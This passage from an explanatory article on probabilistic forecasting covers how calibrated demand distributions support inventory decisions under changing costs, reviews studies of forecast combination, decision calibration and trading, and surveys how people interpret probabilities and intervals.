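Forecasting the whole distribution first also makes it easier to adapt when costs change. Suppose the shop has a network that outputs only the best order for a shortage cost of 9, which is 5 units. If the shortage cost later falls to 4, the best order is 3, and continuing to order 5 costs 13% more than ordering 3. If it rises to 30, the best order is 10, and continuing to order 5 costs 34% more than ordering 10. The shop would have to retrain the network to get the new order, but with the whole distribution it could read off a different quantile. Other shops with the same demand but different costs could use the same forecast.

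### Tests on Walmart, the Royal Air Force and share futures

A forecaster can aim for both accuracy and low cost. In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) averaged the distributions from four methods of forecasting slow-selling items, choosing the weights in several ways. They tested the combinations on 28,903 Walmart sales series and 5,000 spare parts from the Royal Air Force (RAF). The table shows the results when a unit short costs 19 times as much as a unit left over. The score is a version of the CRPS for whole numbers.

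| Aim in choosing the weights | Walmart score | Walmart cost | RAF score | RAF cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1.186 | 124.5 | 1.685 | 132.7 |
| Best score | 1.161 | 124.9 | 1.536 | 132.5 |
| Lowest cost | 1.751 | 121.6 | 1.810 | 135.9 |
| Both | 1.135 | 122.3 | 1.577 | 134.4 |

At Walmart, aiming only for low cost saved 2.6% compared with aiming for the best forecast score, but it made the score 51% worse, which would matter to anyone else using the forecast. Aiming for both kept most of the saving and gave the best score of the four approaches.

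On the RAF parts, the weights chosen for low cost gave the highest cost. They may have fitted noise, because the researchers had only six months of data to choose them. At a 95% service level, the cost depends on rare large orders, and six months of data contain few of them.

The RAF results also depend heavily on the assumed costs. With a shortage cost of 4, the combination with the best score cost 18% more than the cheapest method, which kept an average of 0.2 units in stock and ran short by 7.6. The researchers had no cost figures for the parts, so they reused the costs they had assumed for Walmart. An air force would probably assign a higher cost to a missing part.

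Wang and colleagues also recalculated the costs after changing the shortage cost by 10% or 20%, and the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. This is a mild test, because cutting a shortage cost of 19 by 20% moves the critical ratio only from 0.95 to 0.94.

Another approach is to leave the forecasting model alone and correct its probabilities with the decision in mind. Wright (2026) tried this for trading in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*. An overconfident forecast leads a trader to take positions that are too large and to change them too often, which adds trading costs. Unlike ordinary recalibration, which corrects errors in the probabilities wherever they occur, Wright's method gives more weight to errors that would change the position a lot or that occur when trading is expensive.

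Wright compared the two corrections with uncorrected forecasts on 8,025 minute-by-minute decisions about S&P 500 futures in December 2025. The weighted correction cut the average loss by more than 30%, but ordinary recalibration achieved about four-fifths of that reduction. All three strategies lost money, so not trading would have been better. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the strategies hit their trading limits, giving 16.0% for the uncorrected forecasts and 5.1% for the weighted correction in one place, but 10.9% and 0.2% in another. One month of data from one market is too little to establish the size of the benefit.

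### Calibration where the decision needs it

Full calibration makes a forecast safe for anyone to act on, but it is very hard to achieve. The light switch forecast consists of six probabilities, and a full check would compare outcomes with forecasts separately for every combination of six probabilities that the forecaster ever issues. Decision calibration is a much weaker requirement. It groups the days by which of the six possible orders is best according to the forecast, so there are only six groups to check. Within each group, the average forecast has to match how often each level of demand occurred.

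A simpler example has two actions. Suppose that covering plants costs a grower 10 and a frost on uncovered plants costs 100, so the grower covers them when the chance of frost is above 10%. There are four kinds of night, all equally common:

| Forecast chance of frost | 4% | 8% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency of frost | 0% | 12% | 40% | 20% |

All four forecasts are wrong. But on nights when the grower leaves the plants uncovered, the average forecast and the frequency of frost are both 6%. On nights when the grower covers them, both are 30%. The forecasts are therefore decision-calibrated for this grower. They imply an average cost of 8 a night, which is also the actual average cost of acting on them.

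Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that acting on such a forecast as if it were true is then the best rule for a cautious user, meaning one who wants the best average result that the calibration can guarantee. To see why, suppose the grower knows the forecasts and knows that the averages match within each group, but doesn't know the actual frequencies. Following the forecast costs 8 whatever those frequencies are. All four forecasts might be exactly right, and then no other rule costs less than 8, so no other rule can guarantee a cost below 8.

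The forecast could still be better. A grower who knew the actual frequencies would also cover the plants on the 8% nights and would pay 7.5.

The guarantee also applies only to the decision it was designed for. If covering plants costs a second grower 30, that grower covers them only on nights with a 40% forecast. The forecast implies an average cost of 15.5, but the actual average is 20.5, and never covering would average 18. A forecaster can make one forecast decision-calibrated for several known users by checking the groups for each of them. The proof assumes that users care about average results and choose from a limited list of actions.

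A user can still act cautiously when a forecast isn't decision-calibrated. Networks trained on squared error usually make errors that are uncorrelated with their forecasts, a weaker property than decision calibration. Kiyani and colleagues worked out the safest decision rule for that case and tested it on bicycle-hire data. It did about 2% worse than trusting the forecast under ordinary conditions and about 5% better under conditions they constructed to hurt anyone who trusted the forecast.

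In their weather study, Raeth and Ludwig used a looser version of decision calibration, which compares the cost a forecast implies with the actual cost. Forecast A for the light switch does badly on this measure, because it implies a cost of 5.44 for its order of 3 when the true expected cost is 6.70. Forecast B does better, implying a cost of 6.00 for an order whose true expected cost is 5.70.

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) shows that ordinary calibration checks can miss errors in the estimated cost of a decision. The study simulates a controller that chooses a six-step plan under uncertainty about whether the situation is dangerous. The forecaster used one signal and ignored position and speed. Its average calibration error was about half a percentage point, but it misjudged the cost of the chosen plans by about 4%.

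Preciado then compared two corrections of equal complexity. One used information about how strongly the cost of the chosen plan depended on the forecast, and the other was a general formula based on the signal, position and speed. The first cut costs by 2.6% and the general one by 3.2%, and the general one did better in all 200 repetitions with new data. The comparison favored the general formula because its ingredients matched the formula that generated the simulated danger. Still, together with Wright's results, it suggests that correcting a forecast with better general information can bring most of the benefit of targeting the decision, or more.

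Decision calibration can also fail when the mix of situations changes. If the 8% nights became twice as common as the 4% nights, the first grower would leave the plants uncovered on nights when the forecast averaged 6.7% but frost occurred 8% of the time. In Preciado's simulation, the uncorrected forecaster's error in estimating cost ranged from 0.03 to 0.22, depending on how often the controller started at high speed. The average cost was about 3.

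### What people do with a distribution

The results so far assume that users work out the cheapest action from the forecast. Experiments suggest that people choose better with probabilities than with a single number, at least in simple tasks. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked volunteers to run a road maintenance company, which could pay each night to salt the roads or risk a penalty for ice. Volunteers who saw uncertainty estimates as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions about when to salt. Larger forecast errors made people who saw only the temperature reluctant to act, and this effect was weaker among those who also saw the uncertainty estimates.

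But people who know the distribution don't always use it well. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (2000), Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon told participants the costs and the exact distribution of demand. On average, people ordered too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, so their orders were too close to mean demand. A shop can avoid this by having software calculate the order.

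Such experiments can judge decisions more fairly by the expected loss of each choice, given what the person knew. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn against counting how often a choice turned out to be right. A doctor who diagnoses a skin mark as the most likely disease has reasoned well even if it turns out to be something else, and when one disease is deadly, it may be right to act on a less likely diagnosis. A manager who orders 5 light switches will have some left over on 85% of days, even though that order has the lowest expected cost.

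Outside the laboratory, the true probabilities are unknown and there are few outcomes to learn from. Aitken and colleagues note that a trial of flood forecasts in a single season would observe only one outcome, however many farmers it included. If the forecast gave an 80% risk of flooding and no flood came, the trial would record the cost of the precautions and none of the benefit. They show that if evaluators can identify all the decisions a forecast affects, they are more likely to detect its usefulness by measuring changes in those decisions than by measuring results.

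People also misread probabilities. *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, reports a survey of pedestrians in New York and four European cities. New York was the only city where a majority understood that it rains on three out of ten days with such a forecast. The most common reading in Europe was that it would rain for 30% of the next day. A forecaster can prevent that mistake by saying what the percentage refers to.

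Intervals are harder to interpret, even for experts. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that researchers misinterpret 95% confidence intervals, and they find a similar mistake in descriptions of conformal prediction. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over many cases, but some applied papers describe the result as a personalised measure of uncertainty for an individual patient.

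Users of an interval also have to guess how likely the values inside it are. If two managers know only that tomorrow's sales will probably be between 0 and 5, one might prepare for 5 and the other for the midpoint, and neither choice accounts for the shop's costs. Hullman and colleagues note that a set of possible outcomes, without probabilities, best suits someone who wants to limit the worst case. For most other decisions, calibrated probabilities are easier to use.

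*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research indicating that people may choose more cautiously when a verbal statement of the forecaster's confidence accompanies the numbers. If the probabilities already reflect the forecaster's doubts about the model, as a good predictive distribution should, users who also respond to the statement would be counting those doubts twice.
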